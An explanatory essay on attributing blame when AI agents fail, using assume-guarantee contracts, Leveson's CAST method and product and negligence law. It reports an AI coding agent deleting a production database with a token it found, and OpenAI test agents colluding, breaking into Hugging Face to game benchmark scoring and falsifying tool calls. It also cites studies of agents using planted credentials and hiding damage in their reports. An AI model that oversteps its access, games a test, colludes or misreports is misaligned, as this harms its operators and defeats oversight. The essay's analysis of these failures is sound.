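Blame gave only a modest advantage when the contract was right, and the 2021 study concludes that it "is not critical in a majority of cases". It made a large difference when the contract was wrong. Full checks without blame did worse than no type checks, because they stopped the program as soon as mismatched data crossed the interface. At that point the only modules running were usually those of the client, which was not at fault. Blame identified the boundary between the interface and the library as the source of the problem.

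The two columns are not strictly comparable. The 2021 study included only bugs that would stop the program even without type checks, which favoured the plain error messages. The 2023 study included any interface mistake that the full checks detected, which slightly favoured those checks.

Racket's blame messages include the caveat "assuming the contract is correct". The simulated programmer first accepted that assumption and examined the library, then wrote down the types the library used and found that they conflicted with the interface. This did not show whether the library or the interface was wrong. A person would have to decide that from other evidence, such as how long the library had worked without complaint.

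A "broken" verdict on an agent or tool proves only that the component and its contract disagree. Suppose a hotel tool has always returned the price of the whole stay, but its description, written by someone other than its maker, gives the price as a nightly rate. The tool breaks its contract on every booking longer than one night, including the many that went well. Consistent behavior that others have come to rely on suggests a mistake in the contract.

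### Why suppliers gain by promising little

Vague contracts are a more common danger for AI agents than mistaken ones, because a supplier can benefit from the vagueness. Suppose an agent guarantees never to refund more than the shop's rules allow. The rules allow a refund of $50, but the policy service returns a limit of $500, and the agent refunds $500.

| The policy service promises | The agent may assume | Who is at fault |
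|---|---|---|
| to return a number | nothing about the limit | agent |
| to return a number | that the limit is correct | neither |
| to return the limit in the shop's rules | that the limit is correct | policy service |

The service makes the same mistake in every row but is at fault only in the last, where it made a precise promise. Suppliers can therefore escape blame by promising almost nothing, just as they can by assuming a perfect environment. If customers choose the suppliers least often found at fault, they will reward the vaguest contracts.

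A supplier whose money is at stake will object to a stricter contract, though nobody in the Lazarek experiments did. After a failure, an investigator can still check a stricter guarantee against the old trace if the log includes the events that the guarantee covers. In the refund case, this check would show that the first error came from the service, but not that the supplier breached the contract, because the supplier never agreed to the stricter guarantee. The customer can demand that guarantee in the next contract.

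Some suppliers have good reason to promise little, since a model company cannot honestly guarantee that every answer is correct.

### When every part keeps its contract

In the middle row of the table, the system failed although neither component broke its contract. To rule out such failures, the integrator needs the parts' contracts together to imply the requirement on the whole system. Let A and G be the system's assumption and guarantee, and let Aᵢ and Gᵢ be those of part i. The condition is

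A ∩ (G₁ ∪ not-A₁) ∩ … ∩ (Gₙ ∪ not-Aₙ) ⊆ G

If the outside world behaves as the system assumes (A) and no part breaks its contract, the system must meet its requirement (G). A single trace on which A held and no part broke its contract, but the system violated G, proves that the integrator left a gap in the contracts.

A system can fail even when every agent meets a precise contract. Suppose a travel agency runs two agents. One reserves rooms and pays for them a week before arrival. The other saves money by cancelling any reservation that is still unpaid after 48 hours. Both meet their contracts, but a traveller discovers a week before the trip that the reservation has been cancelled and the hotel is full. Each contract is sensible by itself, but nobody checked whether the two together would ensure that the traveller has a room.

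### Leveson's case against looking for the faulty part

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that failures like this are typical of complex systems with a lot of software. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) presents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that treats safety as a matter of control rather than of reliable parts. Regulators, managers, operators and software each impose limits on the level below them and receive information back. Accidents happen when these limits are inadequate or unenforced. Often, a controller, human or automatic, acts on an incorrect model of the process it controls.

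One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could identify only the most probable cause. When the lander unfolded its legs about 1,500 metres above the surface, the movement made a sensor produce a brief false touchdown signal, which the software stored. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown readings and shut down the engines because of the stored signal. The lander then hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

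Leveson argues that neither the legs nor the software failed. Engineers expected the legs to produce false touchdown signals when they unfolded. The software shut down the engines when it received one, as its requirements specified, and those requirements did not mention false signals. The designers had overlooked how the two parts would interact.

Her method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), follows from this view. The investigator identifies the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it, then maps the people, organisations and programs that were supposed to enforce those limits. For each one, the investigator asks what it did and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator then looks for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure to save money, and finally recommends changes.

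CAST deliberately does not assign blame. Leveson argues that investigators who look for a culprit tend to stop once they find one, and that hindsight makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. In the lander's case, an investigator using CAST would ask why the programmers' requirements left out the false signals, which had already appeared in tests. The investigator would also consider the budget, which a separate NASA review found to be about 30% too small.

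### What contracts could have shown

Contracts could have exposed the missing requirement on the Mars Polar Lander. The software's contract would have needed to include the assumption that a touchdown signal occurs only when the lander is on the ground. An integrator checking this assumption against the other parts' guarantees would have found that the legs could not guarantee this. The engineers could then have changed the software to discard any signal received before the final descent.

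After the crash, contracts would also have supported Leveson's diagnosis. They would have shown that the software's contract was not in force, that the legs met theirs, and that the integrator was responsible for the gap between the two. Without written contracts, the failure can be explained in other ways. The review board said the software designers had not properly allowed for the false signals, which sounds more like a fault in the software.

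The weakness of this reply is that somebody has to write the assumption down. An engineer who thought to do so might have noticed the problem anyway, and Graydon and Bate's warning about unstated assumptions still applies. Matching contracts is most useful when one team knows the assumption and another knows that it is false, as seems to have happened here. It can't reveal an interaction that nobody has thought about, and it doesn't address budgets or management.

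An organisation can use both methods if it keeps them separate. People are less likely to explain their mistakes to an investigator whose findings will decide who pays. International aviation rules have long reflected this by making prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. A company whose agent has failed could likewise use CAST to improve the system and leave the contract verdict to a separate inquiry.

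### Negotiating new assumptions during a run

All these repairs come after a failure, but Reinecke and Schupp propose that components repair their assumptions while the system is running. When a component cannot meet its guarantee, it calculates which assumptions would have to change and the widest acceptable range of values. It sends that range to the component that controls the value, which either returns a new value or rejects the request.

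In their example, one wind turbine stands downwind of another and must produce between 6 and 7 units of power. The wind speed is 8 and the rotor's efficiency is 0.85, but the front turbine removes 30% of the wind, so the output is only 8 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 4.76. The rear turbine calculates that it can meet its target if the loss is no more than 2/17, or about 12%, and sends the front turbine a request to stay within that limit. The front turbine accepts only if it can still meet its own target.

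A request can also travel along a chain. In a second example, a turbine supplies a household through a controller, which balances supply and demand.

| Wind speed | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 | the controller lowers the turbine's production target |
| 3 | the controller asks the household to use less, and the household switches off an appliance |
| 1 | the household refuses, because it must keep at least two appliances on |

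The messages would be valuable evidence for an investigator because they record who asked for what and who refused. They also mean the contract can change during a run, so the investigator must judge each action by the version in force when it happened.

The method is still at an early stage. Reinecke and Schupp assume that the system worked before something disturbed it, and that each component has an exact model of how its neighbours' choices affect its own target. Such a model is possible for a turbine but not for an AI agent that deals with customers and emails.

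Negotiation would also give an agent a new way to avoid its obligations. A refund agent that can't satisfy an angry customer within a $42 limit might ask the policy service for a higher limit, and if another AI agent runs that service, it might agree. The parties would need to decide in advance which terms the components may change by themselves and which only a person may change.

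## The method applied to a deleted production database

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. Nobody had written an assume-guarantee contract for the agent, so an investigator has to work from what the companies published beforehand and disclosed afterwards.

### What happened at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

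On 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but anyone holding it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

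The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data from its own disaster backups on Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.

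In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the main events. He adds that a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the older interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The Deep Dive reports that neither Anthropic nor Cursor made a public statement, so most of what is known about the model and the harness comes from Crane.

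The two first-hand accounts differ on three points:

| Question | Crane, 25 April | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have made a weaker token? | No, every Railway token had full access | Yes, but the process did not make the choice obvious |
| Did the deletion destroy the backups? | Yes, Railway stored them in the same volume | They looked unavailable, and Railway had other copies offsite |
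| Did PocketOS lose data for good? | Three months of data were gone | No, Railway recovered all of it |

The sources disagree about the data mostly because Crane first posted before the recovery. He later posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* in Tom's Hardware. The Deep Dive says that a three-month gap remains, but this probably repeats his first post.

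Both accounts of the token may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Crane complains that no token was limited to one kind of operation. Even a token limited to the project that contained the production database might therefore have allowed the agent to delete the database.

### Which instructions the agent had

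The agent's instructions are the closest thing to a guarantee here, so their wording matters. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is software for tracking changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the agent's deletion of a cloud volume.

Other accounts describe broader rules. Crane showed his rules file to an interviewer from a software company, and ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* describes a rule against running any destructive command the user had not requested. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the agent had instructions not to touch production. An investigator would need the rules file as it stood on 24 April and the full prompt that Cursor sent to the model.

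The agent's explanation, which went viral as a "confession", is weak evidence of why it acted. ServiceNow warns that an agent can produce a fluent explanation with no causal connection to what happened, and recommends relying on session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but experimental evidence supports the warning. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran small models on database tasks with hidden hazards. Agents that did damage failed to give a usable account of it at least a fifth of the time, usually because they ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports they did give omitted or denied the change.

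The explanation can still suggest what to look for. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The session log should show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it.

### What each party had promised

With the boundary drawn around each party in turn, the published documents and the known facts give these results:

| Party | Closest thing to a guarantee | What it did | Verdict |
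|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Anthropic) | none for a single run in any of the accounts | proposed the deletion | none possible |
| Harness (Cursor) | guardrails that "can stop" destructive calls | ran the call | open, depends on the settings |
| Cloud interface (Railway) | runs any request that carries a valid token | ran the request | kept |
| Deployer (PocketOS) | none about which credentials the agent could reach | left a powerful token in a file the agent could read | none possible |

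The second row quotes Cursor's documentation, which Crane cites as a broken promise. Whether Cursor broke it depends on how PocketOS had set up the tool. A Cursor forum thread, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists three settings from around that time: run commands in an isolated sandbox, ask before every command, or run everything without asking. The harness failed if PocketOS had chosen to approve every command, but worked as configured if PocketOS had chosen to run everything. Crane's post does not include PocketOS's setting.

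The verdict is clear only for Railway, which kept its guarantee. Abdelwahab describes the interface's behaviour as a "contract" in which a customer authenticates and requests an operation, and Railway performs it. Automated scripts had relied on this for years. Railway's documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But the guarantee was weaker than Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, expected. He first told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", and the company soon changed the interface to delay deletions by 48 hours.

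Other companies hold some of the missing evidence. Leung and colleagues note that a deployer usually controls its own tool logs and credentials, while the vendor holds details of the model and its safety filters. If a deployer depends on a vendor's records without a legal agreement entitling it to them, they count that as a weakness in the deployer's controls.

### Two contracts for the same agent

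The existing documents do not settle whether the agent behaved correctly, so an investigator can ask what a reasonable contract would have required of the component, which here is the agent (Claude together with Cursor). At least two contracts are defensible.

| | Limited credentials | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | every credential the agent can reach is meant for its task and allows nothing else | none about credentials |
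| Guarantee | the agent changes nothing outside staging | the agent deletes nothing until a person approves that deletion |
| On the trace | the agent could read a token that allowed it to delete production data | the agent sent the deletion request without asking |
| Verdict | not in force | broken |

Under the limited-credentials contract, the order of events does not help PocketOS. The agent read the token before it sent the deletion request, so the assumption had already failed. The one-step-longer rule therefore leads to the same verdict as the plain rule.

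This contract is defensible because PocketOS controlled its own files and Cursor's maker could not know what was in them. However, which files the agent can read may also depend on the harness's sandbox, which is part of the component. It is safer to word the assumption in terms of where PocketOS may store credentials, because only PocketOS controls that.

The confirmation contract is defensible because requiring a person's approval offers protection whatever credentials the agent can access. The guarantee is that no request to delete a volume appears in the trace until a person has approved deleting that volume, and a program can check this. The guarantee should cover every deletion, including those in staging. If it covered only production data, an agent that mistook a production volume for a staging volume would have no reason to ask for approval.

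The confirmation contract is less effective when people must approve many requests, because they stop reading them. Leung and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved most requests and paid less attention as the number grew. It makes sense to reserve confirmation for irreversible actions.

Experiments with planted credentials weaken the case for the limited-credentials assumption. Kaya and colleagues gave agents restricted accounts and put an administrator's credential in a database table. Agents running one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which they saw it, and agents running another, Gemma-4-12B, used it in 4 of 34. In most of these trials, the database had already refused a request. These models are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers found the pattern only after the planned analysis. In the one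 task designed to test for this behaviour, the agents never found the credential. Even so, a supplier can reasonably foresee that an agent may find and use a credential that nobody gave it.

Adding a fallback duty to the limited-credentials contract would bring the two contracts closer together. If the agent found a credential that nobody had supplied for the task, it would have to ask instead of using it. The agent had to search for the token, so it could tell that nobody had supplied it. With this duty, the verdict on the agent becomes "broken" even though the assumption failed.

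### Which single correction would have been enough

The answer depends on what counts as the failure. Railway had offsite copies, so the data was not permanently lost. But the database was deleted, and rental firms went a weekend without their recent bookings.

| Correction | Production volume deleted? | Bookings missing all weekend? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before deleting | only if the person approves | only if the person approves |
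| The token works only for web domains | only if the agent finds another way | only if the agent finds another way |
| Railway delays the deletion by 48 hours | no, if someone cancels it in time | no, if someone cancels it in time |
| PocketOS keeps a current backup elsewhere | yes | no |
| Railway restores its offsite copy at once | yes | no |

Asking first would probably have prevented the deletion. But the agent thought the volume belonged to staging, so it might have asked for permission to delete a staging volume, and a busy developer might have agreed. To guard against this, the request would have to show which database the volume held, using information from Railway rather than the agent's description.

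A narrower token would have blocked this request. The agent could then have stopped, asked for help or looked for another credential, as some agents did in Kaya and colleagues' tests. Nobody has published a replay of the PocketOS session, so it is unknown how likely each outcome was, or how often the same agent, restarted from the same point, would have chosen to delete the volume.

The delay is the most dependable correction because it does not rely on the agent's behaviour. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, which would have left almost the full 48 hours to cancel the deletion. A current backup elsewhere would have shortened the disruption, though it would not have stopped the deletion.

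Kaya and colleagues' experiments also favour protections that work after the mistake. When a script, with no model involved, made the same 22 mistakes on four database systems, the researchers could undo every loss of the protected records using the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend. In trials with live agents, restricted permissions reduced losses on six of eight systems, but the effect was clear on only two. The study also supports keeping backups apart from the data. When agents caused permanent losses on systems with default settings, 215 of the 392 losses involved only a backup copy stored beside the original.

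Kaya and colleagues describe two other cases in which agents deleted production databases. An agent from the coding platform Replit did so in July 2025, and an agent working for DataTalks.Club did so in February 2026. As at PocketOS, the owners recovered their data from a layer the agent could not reach.

The formal test gives a different answer because it identifies culprit sets. A culprit set is a smallest set of faulty components, meaning components that broke a contract, whose correction would have prevented the failure. Railway kept its contract, so it cannot be in a culprit set, even though changing its interface was the most dependable remedy. If PocketOS promised to limit the agent's credentials, PocketOS alone is a culprit set for the deletion, because a correct deployer would have left the agent no credential that could reach production. Under the confirmation contract the agent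 is faulty, but it does not count as a culprit under the strict version of the test, because a correct agent could still have deleted the volume with a person's approval.

An investigator should therefore report the culprit set separately from the recommended repair. PocketOS or the agent may be responsible for the deletion, while the best way to prevent another one is for Railway to delay deletions.

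### What was left to judgement

Writing the contracts down shows that the parties disagree much less about what happened than the public argument suggested. Crane and Abdelwahab both say that the agent found a token and sent a valid request, and that the deletion was immediate. The verdict on the agent depends mainly on whether it was entitled to assume that it would find only suitable credentials, which can't be determined from logs.

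For irreversible actions, the confirmation contract is the fairer of the two. Cursor's maker could build one check for all its customers, whereas each customer would have to find every stray credential. PocketOS also had an excuse for storing the token, because Crane did not know what it allowed and Railway concedes that its process did not make this clear. But calling the contract fairer is a judgement about who should bear a risk, and the case for it would be weaker if PocketOS had deliberately switched off Cursor's approvals.

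The contracts also show a gap between the parts, since nobody had guaranteed that an agent working in staging could not reach production. Leung and colleagues give the incident 0 out of 3 for control, because neither the access to the token nor the design of Railway's storage enforced the boundary described in the instructions. PocketOS had joined Cursor, Claude and Railway into one system, so as the integrator it was formally responsible for the gap. The method does not cover whether it is reasonable to expect a small company to find such a gap.

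### The break-in at Hugging Face

PocketOS combined products from several suppliers. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, one company, OpenAI, supplied both the agents and much of their environment. It was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a target program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages through a software repository they all used.

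METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored their work so that they could cheat. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

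Each agent's environment included all the other agents. Suppose each agent promised not to contact the others, on the assumption that none would contact it. The first agent to post a message would have broken its contract. Any agent that found the message before replying would be excused, because its assumption had already failed. Abadi and Lamport's rule for deciding who failed first would therefore excuse almost every agent on the board, including most of the 700 attackers. All 700 entered systems that were not part of the test, so the contract needs a separate promise to stay out of such systems, with no assumption about other agents.

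The agents' tasks raise a similar problem. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. A contract that assumed a solvable task would not have applied to agents given impossible ones. But OpenAI, which supplied the agents, also chose the tasks and ran the test, so it was responsible for the failed assumption.

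For Hugging Face, the useful boundary is therefore the one around OpenAI's whole test. At that boundary, a promise to keep the agents inside was broken, whichever part failed. A few causes lay outside it. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and OpenAI's technical report describes a previously unknown vulnerability in the repository software. But a company that tests hacking agents can't reasonably assume that all software is secure and that nobody leaks a password. The inner boundaries matter mainly to OpenAI, which has to decide whether to retrain the model, isolate the agents better or remove the impossible tasks.

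### What METR's investigation could establish

Wijk and colleagues had far more evidence than anyone has published about PocketOS. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries. They estimate that this material covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. It was enough to establish which models took part, what instructions they had, how they cooperated and the order of the main events.

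The record had weaknesses that bear directly on attribution:

- **Times.** The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them approximately. That makes close questions about who acted first hard to settle.
- **False entries.** At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
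- **Analysis by a suspect.** The volume of data forced the investigators to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These helpers made errors, and the investigators could not exclude deliberate deception.
- **No replay.** The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. They could not test whether solvable tasks or better isolation would have prevented the attack.

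OpenAI also set the investigation's scope. The official period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company handled the incident. The answers to those questions determine how much of the fault lies in the model and how much in its surroundings. The questions also concern what OpenAI knew, since OpenAI itself reported that agents had used the repository to communicate in May and had caused an outage in early July.

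METR has called for investigations that go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

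## From a contract verdict to legal responsibility

A contract verdict depends only on the contract and the trace, but a court may ask what a company knew and what it could have prevented. Some laws also make a company pay for harm even if its software did everything its contract required.

### Obligation, cause and excuse

*Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get from a trace to a finding of responsibility when AI agents make deals for different companies. The investigator identifies the obligation that was in force, tests what caused the outcome, and then checks whether any excuse applies.

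In one example, a logistics company is carrying goods from a supplier to a buyer when a road closes, and the goods arrive late. If the parties had already agreed on a new date, the delivery may not count as late. If it does, the investigator replays events in a simulation without the closure to see whether the goods would have arrived on time. Even if they would have, the carrier is excused only if the agreed terms cover road closures and valid evidence confirms the closure.

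A legal excuse resembles a failed assumption, but fewer parties qualify for one. Suppose an assume-guarantee contract promises delivery by Friday and assumes that the road stays open. The lorry breaks down on Wednesday and can't be repaired until the following week. The road closes on Thursday. The verdict is "not in force", even under the one-step-longer rule, because the assumption failed before the deadline passed. But an investigator who tests causes first would find that the goods would have been late even if the road had stayed open, so the closure doesn't excuse the late delivery.

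It can be hard to tell which obligation is in force after the parties change their agreement. An amendment about delivery dates may not cover a payment that is due only after the buyer accepts the goods. Wang and colleagues built software that lists every outstanding obligation and rejects an amendment that leaves one out. In cases designed to challenge this check, language-model agents reached a correct outcome 74% of the time with it and 32% without it. A related check, for obligations whose conditions had not yet arisen, gave the opposite result, which the researchers could not explain.

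They tested the analysis of responsibility only in simulations, where they compared it with a simpler method that judges from the pattern of events in the log:

| Evidence missing | Log pattern only | Obligations and causal analysis |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 10% | 80% correct | 100% correct |
| 30% | 65% correct | 100% correct |

When a failure required two faults together, blaming the last entry in the log was never right, while the causal analysis found both faults. In a separate test with severe outside shocks, the full method never wrongly attributed a failure to the supplier.

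The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers gave the method a causal model of the simulated world. After a real failure, someone would have to build such a model and defend it. Wang and colleagues also warn that a complete set of references to terms and evidence does not establish legal responsibility.

### A defective product that kept its contract

Suppose a family buys an agent to tidy its photo collection. The agent may delete an original only if the storage service reports that a backup exists, and its contract assumes that these reports are true. The service reports a backup that doesn't exist, and the agent deletes the only copy of the family's photos. The verdict on the agent is "not in force", but the family may still have a claim against the agent's manufacturer.

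The claim would rest on the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software is a product under the Directive, and whoever develops it is a manufacturer. The family must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

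A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products, including connected ones, that people can be expected to use with it. A storage service that sometimes gives a wrong status is probably foreseeable. The family could argue that a safe agent would have checked that the backup opened, or kept deleted photos for a month.

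The Directive also tends to draw the boundary around the whole product. A digital service counts as a component if it is connected to the product and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Under Article 8, the manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it connected to the product or allowed someone else to connect. If the storage service meets these conditions, its false report can make the agent's manufacturer liable even if the agent's code had no defect.

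| What happened | Contract verdict on the agent | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The storage service sent a false report | not in force | the agent may still be defective (Articles 7 and 8) |
| A hacker planted the false report | not in force | if the agent was also defective, the hacker's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the family (Article 13) |
| The manufacturer withholds the log after a court orders disclosure | open | the court presumes a defect (Articles 9 and 10) |
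| The terms of sale say that the family bears the risk | depends on the contract's wording | the term does not limit the family's claim (Article 15) |

To obtain evidence, the family must first present enough facts to make its claim plausible. A court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. This disclosure rule may leave a gap, because a log that the manufacturer never kept is not at its disposal.

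Another presumption may fill that gap if technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove. The family then need only show that the defect or link is likely, and the court must presume it. A court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under a contract, by contrast, missing evidence about an assumption leaves the verdict open unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

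Some defences resemble the contract rule. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A model company might use this defence if the harness company told it to remove a safeguard. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about a well-known weakness such as prompt injection.

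For AI agents, the Directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data, together with losses that result from these. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have claimed for its database. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the €540 a traveller loses on a non-refundable room. In both cases, the injured party has to rely on its legal agreements or on national law.

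### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates what companies do before anyone suffers harm. It divides duties by role, much as an assume-guarantee contract does.

| Role | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, which develops it or sells it under its own name | control risks, including those from foreseeable misuse; explain the system's limits and conditions of use; make human oversight possible | December 2027 or August 2028 |
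| Deployer of a high-risk system | follow the instructions; appoint competent people to oversee the system; use suitable input data where it controls the data | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Supplier of a component for a high-risk system | agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will receive | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | document the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it | August 2025 |

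The dates for high-risk systems are the delayed ones, and the later of the two is for AI built into regulated products.

The provider's instructions serve as the assumptions in an assume-guarantee contract. The deployer has a legal duty to follow them, so a failed assumption can be the deployer's breach. But the provider can't escape its duties by assuming that deployers will act perfectly, because it must also plan for foreseeable misuse.

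If a firm buys a general office agent and adapts it to screen job applicants, the firm can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. Unless the original provider had clearly ruled out such a change, it must then supply the information the firm needs.

The AI Act would not settle most of the disputes described so far. Its high-risk category includes hiring, credit scoring and access to education, but not ordinary hotel bookings or refunds. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them sue over carelessness, then withdrew it in 2025. A breach of the Act may still help a victim, since a court can presume under the Product Liability Directive that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule.

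### Negligence and foreseeable failures

In common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and England, a victim can sue for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a foreseeable kind.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

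B < P × L

Suppose an approval step costs $500 a year in staff time and removes a 1-in-200 yearly risk of losing a database worth $300,000. The expected loss without the step is $1,500 a year, so omitting it is careless. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they weigh the same considerations.

Whether an agent broke its contract does not settle whether anyone was negligent. A refund agent that overpays once in 1,000 refunds breaks its contract on that occasion, although its supplier may have taken every reasonable precaution. An agent that relies on a false listing may keep its contract, but its deployer may be negligent if the deployer knew the listings were unreliable.

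If a company can foresee that an assumption will fail, it may have to guard against the failure. Another person's wrongdoing does not necessarily release the company from that duty, especially when the risk of that wrongdoing is what made the precaution necessary. For example, a deployer that lets an agent make payments based on any email it receives can't avoid responsibility just by blaming the attacker who wrote one.

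Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, a limit that matters for agents. One exception covers careless statements that somebody reasonably relied on, and the best-known case about a company's chatbot was decided under that exception.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant this fare after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduced fare afterwards and was refused.

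In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

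The tribunal drew the widest boundary, so it did not need to ask whether a supplier had built the chatbot badly. It also rejected what amounts to an assumption that customers would check the chatbot's answer against another page. Air Canada could not explain why a customer should know that one part of its website was more accurate than another.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a statement rather than an action such as a payment or a deletion. It is still a clear example of a company failing to shift responsibility to its software.

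### Dividing the bill between several parties

When several parties are careless, courts in many common-law systems assign each a percentage of the fault, which need not match its Shapley value.

A further rule determines who actually pays. Suppose a deployer suffers a $100,000 loss that the law compensates. A court finds the deployer 20% at fault, the harness company 50% and the tool company 30%, but the harness company is bankrupt.

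| Rule | What the deployer can recover from the tool company |
|---|---|
| Each defendant is liable for the whole loss, less the claimant's share | $80,000 |
| Each defendant is liable only for its own share | $30,000 |
| Any fault by the claimant defeats the claim | nothing |

All three rules exist in the United States, the last in only a few states. Many other states reject a claim if the claimant's share of the fault reaches about half. The EU's product liability rules are closest to the first row. Under them, either of two companies liable for the same damage may have to pay for all of it, and a court may reduce the payment if the victim was also at fault.

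### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued two OpenAI companies over the break-in at Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state calls the event "OpenAI's attack", attributing it to the company rather than the agents.

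Despite this language, California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, not for negligence. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second protects rights shared by a community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. Florida's earlier suit over ChatGPT, by contrast, includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

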